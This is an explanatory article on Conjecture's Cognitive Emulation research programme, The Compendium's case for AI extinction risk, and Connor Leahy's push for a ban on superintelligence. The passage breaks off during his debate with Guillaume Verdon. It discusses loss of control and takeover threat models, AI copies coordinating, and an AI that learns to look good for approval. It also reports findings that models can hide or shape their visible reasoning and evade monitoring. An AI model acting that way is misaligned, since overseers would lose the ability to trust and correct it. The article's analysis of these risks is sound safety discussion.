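# Conjecture in 2024 and 2025: Cognitive Emulation, The Compendium and the campaign against superintelligence

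## What was Conjecture, and what was it trying to build?

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Two years earlier, Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, an open-source community that built large language models (LLMs) and released them for free. An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were each the largest open LLM when they were released.

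Conjecture was a for-profit company. In its launch announcement, it named among its backers the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022. It started with seven people in a cramped coworking space and had 20 staff by February 2024, as Leahy reported in *2 Years* (2024).

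The founders had in mind two kinds of AI that nobody had yet built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed humans in nearly every ability. Leahy wrote in 2024 that nobody had a solution to alignment for AGI, so Conjecture had taken on a part of the problem that he considered much easier and called control. This meant working out how to build AI that does what its makers tell it and nothing more, and whose makers know what it can and cannot do. The company first tried several lines of research, including interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. By Leahy's account, it spent many months on dead ends before settling on one design.

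### Cognitive Emulation

That design was Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), a proposal to build AI that reasons in human-like steps, so that people can follow its reasoning and limit what it can do. Conjecture introduced it on 25 February 2023 in *Cognitive Emulation*, which described the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs".

A system is boundable if its makers can tell in advance where its abilities stop. An aligned AGI would be able to do nearly anything, and people would be safe from it only because it had the right goals. A bounded system would be safe because of known limits on what it can do, so its makers would not have to settle its goals first. Conjecture thought this was a far simpler target than alignment, and a useful step towards it. The company withheld most of the technical detail from *Cognitive Emulation* because, it said, other developers were racing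 to build the most powerful and general AI they could.

In July, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave a fuller account. It describes a "default path" on which a developer trains the most intelligent model possible as a central brain, tunes it to be as general as possible, turns it into an autonomous agent, and gives it tools and an open environment to act in. To build a CoEm, developers instead write down the steps a person would take to do the same job and use ordinary software for as many of them as they can. They use an LLM only for the steps that need one, preferably a model trained for that narrow purpose, and they keep a human in the loop.

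A firm might want to check its incoming invoices for errors. On the default path, it gives an agent the inbox and the accounts and asks it to find the errors. If the agent passes a bad invoice, nobody can tell which judgement went wrong. On the CoEm path, somebody first sets out the steps a careful clerk follows: read the supplier's name, find the order, compare the sums and query any difference. A small model reads the name, plain code compares the sums, and each step leaves a record that the firm can inspect and correct. The system can't do anything else with the accounts, because nobody built a step for it.

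Conjecture's deeper objection to the default path was that developers use gradient descent to shape a complete policy, from what the system perceives to what it does, so the system's goals come out of a process that nobody understands. Gradient descent is the training procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and the company considers it a good way to learn about the world. *Our Story* compares the LLM to an engine. The Wright brothers first built a glider that could fail without killing the pilot and added the motor later, and Conjecture saw CoEm as the aircraft around the engine.

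By February 2024 Leahy had written that the company broke tasks into primitive building blocks, which its combinations of LLMs and ordinary software could perform "with perfect accuracy". He claimed that a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

Accuracy matters more here than in most AI products, because errors compound across the system's many steps. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and the failures are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of a hundred only about 37%. The scheme therefore depends on blocks that almost never fail. Leahy claimed perfect accuracy but gave no error rate for the blocks, no list of the tasks and no comparison with any other system. The company's 2023 introduction and December 2024 roadmap didn't include any measured results for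 a CoEm either.

### The roadmap of December 2024

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) recast CoEm as the last stage of a software engineering programme. Leahy and Alfour used the term "cognitive software" for programs that carry out instructions a person could follow but ordinary code cannot express. Their test is whether one could write the instructions on a sheet of paper and hand it to an intern.

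Leahy and Alfour drew their account of what was wrong with AI from a story that a former Oracle employee told on the forum Hacker News. Oracle's database consists of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. After each change, engineers run millions of tests over several days and then work through the thousands that fail. Leahy and Alfour considered neural networks worse still, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one piece of code by itself. AI developers score the whole model on sets of tasks, and a fix that raises one score often lowers another without warning.

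The story is second-hand, but it only illustrates the argument. Leahy and Alfour argued that in most engineering, people can build only as far as they understand, and that a program that outgrows its programmers' understanding eventually becomes impossible to extend. An LLM becomes more capable when its developers add data and computing power, even if nobody understands it any better. It therefore lacks this natural limit, which they wanted to restore by rebuilding AI from parts that engineers could read and test. They divided the work into five phases, but the company had already worked on the fourth and fifth while it was still building the first two.

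In the first phase, Conjecture built Tactics, a web platform that the public could use. The company's researchers had lost more time to databases, logins and servers than to a lack of ideas, so Tactics handled that work. A developer wrote a short program, which could be a single line asking an LLM for a random furry animal, and Tactics turned it into a service that other programs could call over the internet. Tactics stored data, managed user accounts and let the developer switch between LLM suppliers.

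The company published two tutorials for Tactics that December, while it was still an alpha (early test) version. Conjecture's *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* walks through a working game, Endless Alchemy, in which players combine words and try to reach "House" in as few moves as possible. *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!* (Edwards, 2024) shows how to make a chat game in which the player has three lives and names as many animals as possible. The games show that the platform ran, but they don't test the idea that cognitive software is safer, because a word game has nothing in it that needs to be bounded.

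The second phase was CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics, a new language about halfway between a programming language and a way of writing prompts. Conjecture modeled it on Coq, a proof assistant, which helps mathematicians construct proofs and checks every step. Coq's users direct the search for a proof with commands called tactics, written in a small language called Ltac. Ltac keeps track of what the user has assumed and what remains to be shown. If a user puts the word "try" before a tactic and the tactic fails, Ltac restores the proof to its previous state.

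Programs that call LLMs may need to return to an earlier state, because a call can fail in ways no one foresees and the program may act on the bad answer before the failure shows. In an ordinary language, the programmer must save and restore the whole program's state by hand. Leahy and Alfour wanted this to take one keyword, and they could add such features directly because they controlled CTAC's interpreter, the program that runs the code. They also wanted commands that would choose the most relevant tactic for a situation, or review what a program had just done and halt it until a human had checked. Two other keywords were only ideas. With "reflect", a system would comment on its own recent steps, and with "reify", it would turn those steps into a new tactic.

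Anyone could try CTAC on the Tactics site, but its makers called it an early proof of concept that was far from complete. They preferred a new language to a library for an existing one because popular languages have accumulated decades of clutter. Much of that clutter is code that other people have already written and tested, and the makers did not discuss the drawback of starting without it.

#### Voyager and the problem of scale

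The roadmap's third phase moves from tools to a research problem. Leahy and Alfour distinguished horizontal scaling, or handling more tasks of about the same difficulty, from vertical scaling, or handling harder ones. Their example of horizontal scaling was Voyager, a system by other researchers that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft.

GPT-4 acts in the game only through short JavaScript programs, called skills, which it writes in response to a series of prompts. The programs act through a software interface. Voyager saves these skills, and new ones can call earlier ones, so a program for a hard task can build on existing code. The system therefore stores what it learns as code that a person can read, and the underlying model does not change. Leahy and Alfour called this a "Crystalline Learning System".

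They then imagined such a system with a keyboard, a mouse and an ordinary computer in place of Minecraft. They wrote that it would be unsafe if left alone, since nothing would limit what it might learn to do. But its skills would still be programs, so people could review each one before it ran, watch and pause it while it ran, or study the record afterwards. People could also write the skills themselves.

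Voyager's skill library shows how this goes wrong. Early in a run it held sensible skills such as `craftChest` and `mineCoalOre`. Later additions included `catchFiveFishSafely`, `mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. A competent programmer would write one mining skill that takes the ore, tool and quantity as parameters. Judging by the names, GPT-4 had written the quantity and tool into the skills, so each new combination needed another near-copy. A person can still read any one of these programs, but the collection is harder to review, because the reviewer has to work out which of several versions the system will use and whether a correction to one has been made in the others.

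This is a serious problem for CoEm because its case for safety depends on people being able to follow the system. Leahy and Alfour called it the key problem the third phase had to solve. They proposed remedies from established software practice: stricter type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs; better debuggers; and measures of complexity that would flag tangled code. They had built some debugging tools for their own use but judged them unready for release. Even with a tidy library, how GPT-4 decides what code to write would remain opaque.

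The fourth phase dealt with changing the model itself. Some things don't fit well into small programs, such as a writing style, a task that has to run fast, or facts the model needs in the background of everything else. Developers normally add these by training the model on more data and checking whether its scores rise. Leahy and Alfour proposed "deliberate teaching" instead. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, test whether the model had absorbed it and what else it had inferred from it, and undo the change if the result was unwelcome. One unwelcome result they describe is a model learning about human psychology from programmers' code comments.

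An LLM that has already read much of the internet is poorly suited to this, because nobody knows everything it contains. Leahy and Alfour therefore proposed an "Empty Language Model", which would first learn patterns without facts and then receive facts one at a time. Its makers would know what had gone in and which generalisations the model had drawn, a record the roadmap calls "cognitive provenance". Leahy and Alfour did not explain how to assemble text that teaches patterns of thought without facts, and it is far from obvious that the two can be separated so cleanly. They judged a true Empty Language Model too expensive for the company to build and worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. They called the research highly speculative and reported significant progress without giving results.

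CoEm proper was the fifth phase of the roadmap and the least detailed. Programs would emulate the way people solve problems, with mathematics as a test. Mathematicians pass on many proof techniques by word of mouth, and a major milestone would be to distil these intuitions into a form that software could reuse at scale. Experts would teach the system through long exchanges and come to understand their own subject better in the process. Leahy and Alfour left the question of what human cognition consists of, and how to reproduce it, for "another day", so the research programme's central question still had no public answer nearly two years after the first proposal.

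### Objections, and the end of the company

Critics noticed this gap from the start. In the comments under *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, one reader asked for a concrete research path and another wrote that the proposal sounded "like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". The roadmap comes closest to a reply, but while it is concrete about the first two phases, it is vague about the last.

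Several readers doubted that a CoEm could compete with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One thought the project would have had to start seven years earlier. Another expected a CoEm to be harder to build than an AGI, because it resembled the hand-designed AI that researchers had pursued for decades before deep learning overtook it. A more hopeful reader pointed to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a team with a different method started years after the first and finished at about the same time.

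Conjecture had two answers. The first was Leahy's commercial argument that businesses wanted a system that executed instructions reliably, not "a quirky brain in a jar". The second was about safety: Conjecture conceded in its 2023 introduction that CoEm systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, but said this was the point because it knew of no safe way to build superintelligence. That position is coherent, but it protects nobody if another company builds superintelligence anyway. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged this near the end of the roadmap, where they assumed that the world would choose not to go straight for ASI and referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan, for how that might happen. Even if their engineering programme worked, it could fail at its purpose unless a political campaign also succeeded.

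Other readers questioned whether a human-like structure makes a system safe. One said that humans are hard to interpret and easy to mislead, and that building a system from many components doesn't by itself make it understandable, so its makers have to show that their particular design is. Another noted that a CoEm could run much faster than a person and in many copies, so a crowd of human-level systems might together be well beyond human level. A reader with a background in neuroscience countered that engineers can read and edit every connection in a piece of software, wipe its memory, or run it through the same test thousands of times, none of which anyone can do to a person.

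Conjecture replied that a well-built CoEm would shift the danger from misalignment, where the system pursues the wrong goals, to misuse, where a person uses it for the wrong goals. It said the makers would know during development what the system could do and would have guarantees about its behaviour in use. The sceptics wanted to see those guarantees, but the company never published one for a working system. The point about speed and numbers also stands, because thousands of components working together could still do things that the limits on each one don't prevent.

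Critics in the alignment field also complained in 2023 that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. The company had released a transcription service, Verbalize, early that year, and many of its interpretability researchers had left after the turn to CoEm. Leahy saw no conflict because, in his view, customers who wanted dependable software wanted the same thing as people who wanted controllable AI. He said Conjecture had begun working with its first enterprise customers but did not name them.

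The products only partly support that argument. Reliability and safety overlap, and a firm that pays for auditable software pays for something CoEm requires. But Tactics made it easier to build applications on other companies' LLMs, the same opaque models that CoEm was supposed to make unnecessary at the centre of a system. By the end of 2024, Conjecture could offer customers only the part of its roadmap that depended least on its theory of safety.

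In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective on his Substack that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He had previously advised the organization.

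## What does The Compendium argue, and how was it received?

In October 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, released *The Compendium*, a long web document about extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. They wrote it for people who knew nothing about AI, and they wanted those people to help stop the race to AGI. Conjecture's roadmap, published that December, relied on the political case in *The Compendium*.

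Most of the arguments were old, as the authors acknowledged, but nobody had combined them into one worldview. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a podcast interview published on 22 November, Leahy said the case was scattered across blog posts and interviews, most of them full of jargon and aimed at specialists. He also thought many people who wrote about AI risk had conflicts of interest that kept them quiet about the politics. He wanted to "drive a wedge" between those who would stop AGI and those who hoped to build it carefully. Both groups called themselves the AI safety movement, and officials in Washington were baffled to hear that AI might kill everyone but that they shouldn't ban it.

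Leahy said he could criticise anyone because his money didn't really depend on anyone. This was only partly true, since he ran a for-profit AI company with outside investors.

### The argument, step by step

1. Developers grow modern AI rather than write it. They run a training procedure over a huge pile of data and get a program that nobody composed line by line, so they can't tell beforehand what it will be able to do. Progress has come mostly from more data, chips and money, and much less from new insights.

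2. AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. The authors see intelligence as a bundle of smaller tasks, and AI takes over more of them every year. An AI that could do everything a person does at a computer could also do AI research. Its owners could run a million copies, and whatever one copy learned, the rest could have a second later.

3. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Humans have wiped out many species without bearing them any malice, and the authors expect a superintelligence to reshape the world with the same indifference to people. To prevent this, its makers would have to work out what humanity wants, although cultures and religions disagree, and foresee the consequences of acting on it. The authors think this would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars.

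4. Present safety work won't provide that control. The authors call much of it whack-a-mole, because developers train away each bad behaviour they notice and leave its cause alone. They also object that governments don't enforce the companies' safety policies and that the companies can rewrite them at will.

5. Particular groups drive the race, for reasons of their own. Some believe that AGI will bring utopia and others want power or money, so the authors don't expect any of them to stop voluntarily.

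6. Citizens can oppose the race. Leahy said that most of the powerful people he met had not weighed the arguments and rejected them. They had simply never heard them, and ordinary people could change that by explaining the problem patiently.

### Where a critic can get off

The claim that developers grow AI is the best supported, because it describes how training works. It shows that developers can't guarantee what a model will do, but not that the model will do something terrible. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked why these hidden bugs hadn't stopped OpenAI from selling a useful chatbot for years. Leahy replied that the harm was already large and pointed to scams, fake accounts and artists losing their work. His main answer was that people can put up with an unreliable chatbot but not with an equally unreliable system that has power over armies and governments. That is reasonable, but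 it only matters if someone builds such a system.

The Compendium relies on a trend and its authors' own judgement to predict how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that it would take "six months or less". There are good reasons to expect fast progress, since AI systems can be copied and run quickly, but he gave no calculation for the six-month figure. He also insisted that there is no science of intelligence. He said that nobody can prove how intelligent a system must be to drive a car, and that the scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls with more data and computing power, don't show which abilities it will gain. The Compendium concludes that people must go by the observed trend. But without a theory of intelligence, nobody can predict a six-month leap any more than they can rule it out.

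Docker said that at 18 he had decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars looked so close, but the last percent of reliability then took years. Leahy answered that on an exponential curve, something halfway to its goal is one doubling from the end. This is true of a quantity that doubles, such as the length of task an AI can finish, but reliability may not improve that way. To go from 99% to 99.9%, engineers have to remove nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and these may be the hardest ones. So someone can accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect a gradual transition, with time to correct mistakes.

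The control step relies most heavily on analogy. One forum reader drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with extinct species, because as humans became more knowledgeable, they created nature reserves and even began trying to bring back the mammoth. Another pointed out that armies could overthrow most governments but seldom do, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. A third replied that a coup is hard because the plotters have to coordinate, and a fourth argued that copies of one AI would coordinate much more easily than people do. These comparisons don't settle much, because nobody knows which of them a superintelligence would resemble.

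A more damaging objection is that the LLMs people already use understand human values quite well and mostly act on them, so it is unclear why small flaws should become fatal as the models grow more capable. One reader looked for the answer in *The Compendium* and found only an explanation of why a powerful AI with bad goals would do more harm. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay that develops the optimistic view, puts the difficulty somewhere between that of the steam engine and the Apollo programme, and argues that several older fears don't apply to LLMs.

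Leahy answered in the interview that good behaviour under training proves little. A dog that has had breakfast will beg for another from an owner who doesn't know, and an AI that learns from approval may likewise learn to look good. He compared current methods to ladders, which people can keep building taller without ever reaching the moon. But he thought developers could solve alignment in small steps if everyone stopped after each new model until they understood every part of it. In his view, the companies were taking the largest steps they could get away with.

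The point about dogs is a good reason to distrust test results, but it doesn't show that a model which behaves well is secretly misaligned. The optimistic essay is also closer to Leahy's view than one might expect. According to the essay, alignment is only an estimated 10% to 20% done, and researchers are unlikely to finish before superintelligence arrives. It differs from *The Compendium* much more on how hard the problem is than on whether there is enough time.

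The authors admitted that the extinction argument needed more detail, and said that very technical readers raised this complaint far more than others did. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) later supplied some of that detail by sorting and illustrating scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. It presents these as avoidable possibilities, so sceptics still have no answer on how likely the scenarios are.

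The Compendium was right that AI companies wrote their own safety rules and could change them, but it was less careful about what the rules contained. It accused the industry of waiting for harm before acting. A reader pointed out that under responsible scaling policies, at least on paper, a company defines a dangerous level of capability in advance and commits to safeguards before a model reaches it. The Compendium also quoted Anthropic's statement that the company generally didn't publish "this kind of work", in order not to speed up AI, and treated the release of its Claude model as a contradiction. The same reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic explains why it first held Claude back and then released it. One can still think the release was a mistake, but Anthropic had been open about it.

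### Why the companies race

*The Compendium* sorts the people behind the race to build AGI into five groups. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the categories were useful but overlapped. Utopists believe they must build AGI first because they are the good guys. Leahy said this group included Anthropic, many people at OpenAI and the effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Big Tech companies want power and now pay for most of the work. Accelerationists see all technology as good. Zealots, a small group, would welcome AI replacing humanity. Opportunists are in it for the money and were previously in blockchain. Leahy feared the utopists most because he thought the promise of a wonderful enough future could justify almost anything, whereas a greedy corporation is at least predictable.

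The history behind this is fairly well established. The Buddhism and AI Initiative's *Timeline of the AGI Movement* (2026) traces the idea of AGI from science fiction through the mailing lists of the 1990s to DeepMind and OpenAI. It draws on *The Compendium*, an independent researcher's archive, and a paper that calls AGI largely a fantasy serving capitalist ends, and it finds that all three agree on the outline. But the origin of an idea doesn't show why people act on it today, and according to the timeline, commercial incentives had partly buried the ideology by 2023.

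The companies' best defence is that someone more reckless will build AGI if they don't, so the head of an AI company might race because they fear extinction. Leahy granted that racing could be rational for each company, but said that anyone who truly believed this would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper and beg for help in stopping everybody. Instead, he said, the companies asked for voluntary commitments and further study, as tobacco firms once did. He cited a Senate hearing where, by his account, a senator took an old warning about humanity's survival from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to be about jobs, and Altman did not correct the mistake.

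The tobacco comparison is strained because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged the danger publicly in 2023, when they signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leahy's account is also hard to refute. He argued that anybody worried enough to stop would already have left the industry, so on his account an executive who plays down the risk is a product of that selection, and one who admits it and keeps building looks like they are acting in bad faith. His more solid point is that the companies continued to build after the warning.

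People make the same defence for countries, usually with China as the reckless party. Leahy said the argument is "live, but it's wrong". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He said the AGI race is different because everyone dies if China races, and America racing too would only make that happen slightly sooner.

This follows only if control is close to impossible. Suppose that China races regardless, that an American values a superintelligence under Chinese control half as much as one under American control, and that each country is equally likely to win a race. If a rushed project has a 30% chance of staying under control and an American halt would raise that to 40%, racing is worth 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and halting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so racing is slightly better. If the rushed project's chance is only 20% and a halt would still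 raise it to 40%, racing is worth 0.15 and halting is better. These numbers are invented, but they show that Leahy's reply on China can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept his view of control.

The argument about motives is the least essential one in *The Compendium*. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one is dangerous however well-meaning the builders are. Their motives matter mainly for deciding whether to reason with them or regulate them.

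### What readers made of it

Forum readers generally welcomed the attempt to set out a complete view, and several found it a good overview. Many of their complaints were about tone. One reader objected to the prologue's statement that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. The reader thought it would suggest that AI developers were trying to cause harm, and that people who knew the field would stop reading. The authors answered that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", meant to contrast with the rest of the document, and that they would wait to see whether it put people off. Another reader wanted the introduction to admit how crazy the idea of a murderous AI sounds to most people. One of the authors replied that such hedging would make them sound more uncertain than they were.

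One reader criticized The Compendium's advice to citizens, noting the mismatch between calling AI the most important problem in the world and suggesting that people post on Twitter and talk to their friends. The same reader pointed out that most of the proposals were for people outside government and asked what those inside it, or willing to join, should do. One author replied that government work was "good and necessary", with some caveats, but stressed that the other authors held different views on governance. The author added that they had cut a section on how these actions add up to preventing extinction because they couldn't get the point across in time for the release.

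That section would have had to support the last step of the argument, which had little other support. In the interview, Leahy described a man who emailed his elected representatives a weekly summary of AI news and got three meetings as a result. He asked listeners for an hour or two a week and warned them against giving up everything for the cause, because they would burn out. This is sensible advice for recruiting volunteers, but three meetings are weak evidence that volunteers could bring about an international halt.

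Readers also found factual errors. *The Compendium* said that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now cost $20, but the $43,000 was for the full model and the $20 was for a version less than a tenth of its size. Training the full model now cost about $250, so the cost had fallen roughly 170-fold, not 2,000-fold. Another passage compared the electricity for training a modern AI to the yearly use of up to 1,000 American households, but a reader calculated that the figure for one of Meta's recent models was about 3,800 households.

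The authors called *The Compendium* a living document. They agreed to correct the GPT-2 comparison and check the electricity figure, and said they were working on a stronger argument about extinction. One of them wanted a second version to include larger projects for experienced people and an account of who had done most to inform the public.

### The claims two years later

The Compendium's warning about the pace of AI has held up well. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Leahy's timing looks weaker. In November 2024 he placed the deadline "in the next couple of years", and AI has not yet reached his threshold of doing everything a person can do at a computer. In *Introducing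 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its new model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI does a real freelance project at least as well as a professional. The best score a year earlier was 2.5%. Nobody can test whether superintelligence follows within six months until an AI reaches that threshold.

*The Compendium*'s prediction that nations would soon back the race came true within nine months. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, according to the *Timeline of the AGI Movement*. *The Compendium*'s claim that the barrier to entry was "low and quickly diminishing" was less accurate. It may be true of copying last year's models, but by early 2026 OpenAI had raised close to $60 billion to stay at the frontier.

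On safety, *The Compendium* compared humans checking an AI's research to preschoolers reviewing a million Einsteins. One forum reader had expected a smaller gap, with good scientists checking somewhat better ones and forcing them to reveal their thinking as they work. Making AIs reveal their thinking now looks like a less dependable check. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

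The public attention that the authors wanted came in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that month, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The immediate cause was a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies that *The Compendium* had told readers to oppose.

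## What did Connor Leahy want halted, and how did he defend it?

*The Compendium* asked citizens to oppose the race to AGI, but a government needs to know exactly what to forbid. Leahy's proposals changed between 2023 and 2025. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year he called for a moratorium on frontier training runs, enforced through a cap on computing power. By December 2025 he wanted an international ban on superintelligence.

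The pause would have ended on its own, and no major developer observed it. A cap on computing power lasts longer and is fairly easy to check, because officials can count chips and don't have to judge what a model can do. But a fixed cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years the cap allows models that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. A ban on superintelligence doesn't weaken in this way, since it applies to the result rather than the computing power used, but officials must recognise a forbidden project before it succeeds.

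Leahy called for a ban on superintelligence on 1 December 2025, when he and Alfour testified to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) records three requests. Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction. It should begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and to restrict and monitor its precursors, such as AI that improves itself. It should also prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil. Leahy gave no end date for the ban, but he justified it by the lack of scientific consensus that anyone could build superintelligence safely, so in principle it could end if scientists reached that consensus. He warned about superintelligence again in 2026, when he testified to a committee of the Senate of Canada for ControlAI.

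Leahy did not want to stop all AI. He told the committee that he and Alfour enjoyed many of the products already on the market and wanted to "continue forward into more powerful applications". He cited nuclear power as a model, since it became safe and useful only after decades of regulation and safety engineering. Alfour proposed strict rules and strong liability for present systems. Leahy wanted companies to bear that liability because they are better able to prevent harm than their users.

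The limit of permitted AI is unclear. Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and can act beyond human control. He said people probably wouldn't recognise the first such system until it was too late. A law that applied only once a system met this definition would therefore fail, so a ban would depend mostly on the rules for precursors. Alfour called these "a moving target", because more things become precursors as superintelligence gets easier to build. A company working on more powerful applications couldn't tell from the testimony when it would have to stop.

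Between *The Compendium* and the hearing, Leahy moved from opposing AGI to asking for a ban on superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI within six months, so a government that shared his view would have to step in at about the same point despite the seemingly weaker demand.

### Why he wanted governments to act

At a Fortune conference in London on 15 April 2024, Leahy argued that companies shouldn't have to answer questions that concern all of society (Pringle, 2024, *Asking Big Tech to police AI*). He said it was "not the responsibility of oil companies to solve climate change", and that governments had to stop them from causing it or at least make them pay for the damage.

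Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme a year earlier, so asking for regulation didn't set Leahy apart from the industry. The oil comparison only holds for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, such as a spill, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. In Canada, Leahy and Alfour proposed liability for ordinary AI and prohibition for superintelligence.

In June 2025, on the podcast The Great Simplification, Leahy summed up his warning about extinction by asking "who would win" if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources. He told the Canadian committee that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently estimated that the companies understood perhaps 3% of their own systems, a figure Leahy thought somewhat too high. He also warned that once an AI could build better AIs, it might already be too late to intervene.

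Leahy makes the same argument against firms that promise a safe superintelligence. Alfour told the committee that the companies' plans for control were "at best ungrounded and speculative", where they existed at all. If that is right, good intentions are not enough to exempt a company from the halt. Under this argument, the builder must prove that its system is safe, as regulators require for a nuclear reactor. The argument doesn't show that no builder could ever do so.

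As precedent for a treaty, Leahy cited two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987: a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These agreements show that rivals can cooperate. But scientists had already measured the hole in the ozone layer, while the harm from superintelligence is still a forecast. Manufacturers could also develop other chemicals to sell, whereas a government that gives up superintelligence has no substitute that promises the same power.

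### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Leahy had defended the idea of a ban at much greater length on 3 February 2024, against Guillaume Verdon, who distrusted the whole approach. Verdon is a physicist who founded a company that makes computing hardware for AI. As "Beff Jezos" on Twitter, he started effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible. In his podcast interview *Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman explained that e/acc's followers consider rapid progress the most ethical course and see AI as a great social equaliser. AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* describes the movement as starting in reaction to pessimism that had spread through companies, the media and whole nations.

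Verdon's writings also lean on physics, in particular the Crooks fluctuation theorem. This compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^S

Here S is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy loosely measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. A process that produces ten units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Verdon takes results like this to mean that nature favours systems that capture energy and use it up, including living things and growing civilisations. Supporters of e/acc want to further this tendency.

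#### Should any technology be banned?

In Machine Learning Street Talk's nearly three-hour *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Leahy and Verdon didn't get to AI until the second hour. Leahy first asked whether Verdon would ban any technology at all. If Verdon said no, he would have to defend the worst invention Leahy could think of, while a yes would leave them arguing only about which technologies to ban.

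*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* is a set of running notes by a viewer who leaned towards e/acc in practice but still found the first hour "insufferable". The viewer thought Leahy's questions were fairly direct and that Verdon dodged them for no good reason before eventually granting that some technologies should possibly be banned. That concession rules out objecting to all bans in principle, but it doesn't settle whether AI should be banned.

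They then discussed leaded petrol, a good test of whether markets correct mistakes. From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Buyers had little reason to demand a change, because they got the benefit while everyone else breathed the lead. The case supports Leahy's view that governments sometimes have to step in, but it also supports Verdon's distrust of regulators. In 1926, after workers had died making the additive, a US government panel examined it and found no good grounds for a ban. The United States didn't finish removing it from petrol for cars until 1996. Neither lesson applies easily to superintelligence, where Leahy doesn't think anyone would have seventy years to fix a mistake.

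#### A recipe for destroying the universe

Leahy's next case was more extreme. Physicists can't rule out that empty space is in a "false vacuum", which is stable for now but doesn't have the lowest possible energy. If one spot dropped to a lower-energy state, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows how to cause this, but Leahy imagined that somebody found a method and wanted to publish it. Anyone who would stop them from publishing accepts that some knowledge is too dangerous to share.

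Leahy also used the case against e/acc's own goal. Verdon said that the movement wanted to maximise free energy, and Leahy asked whether it should therefore want to collapse the vacuum. Some viewers considered this an unfair trick. Free energy is energy that can do work, and nobody would be left to use it after a collapse, so the goal as Verdon stated it doesn't obviously require one. But his writings suggest a slightly different goal, using up free energy as fast as possible, which is much more vulnerable to Leahy's question. Because that goal is presented as a law of physics, its defenders can't add reasonable exceptions, as they could if they simply valued growth.

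The thought experiment is a good argument against an absolute rule, but not against much else. People disagree about AI because they can't agree on how dangerous it is, and the thought experiment assumes an answer by using a recipe for destroying the universe, which everyone agrees is dangerous.

#### Risk, growth and value

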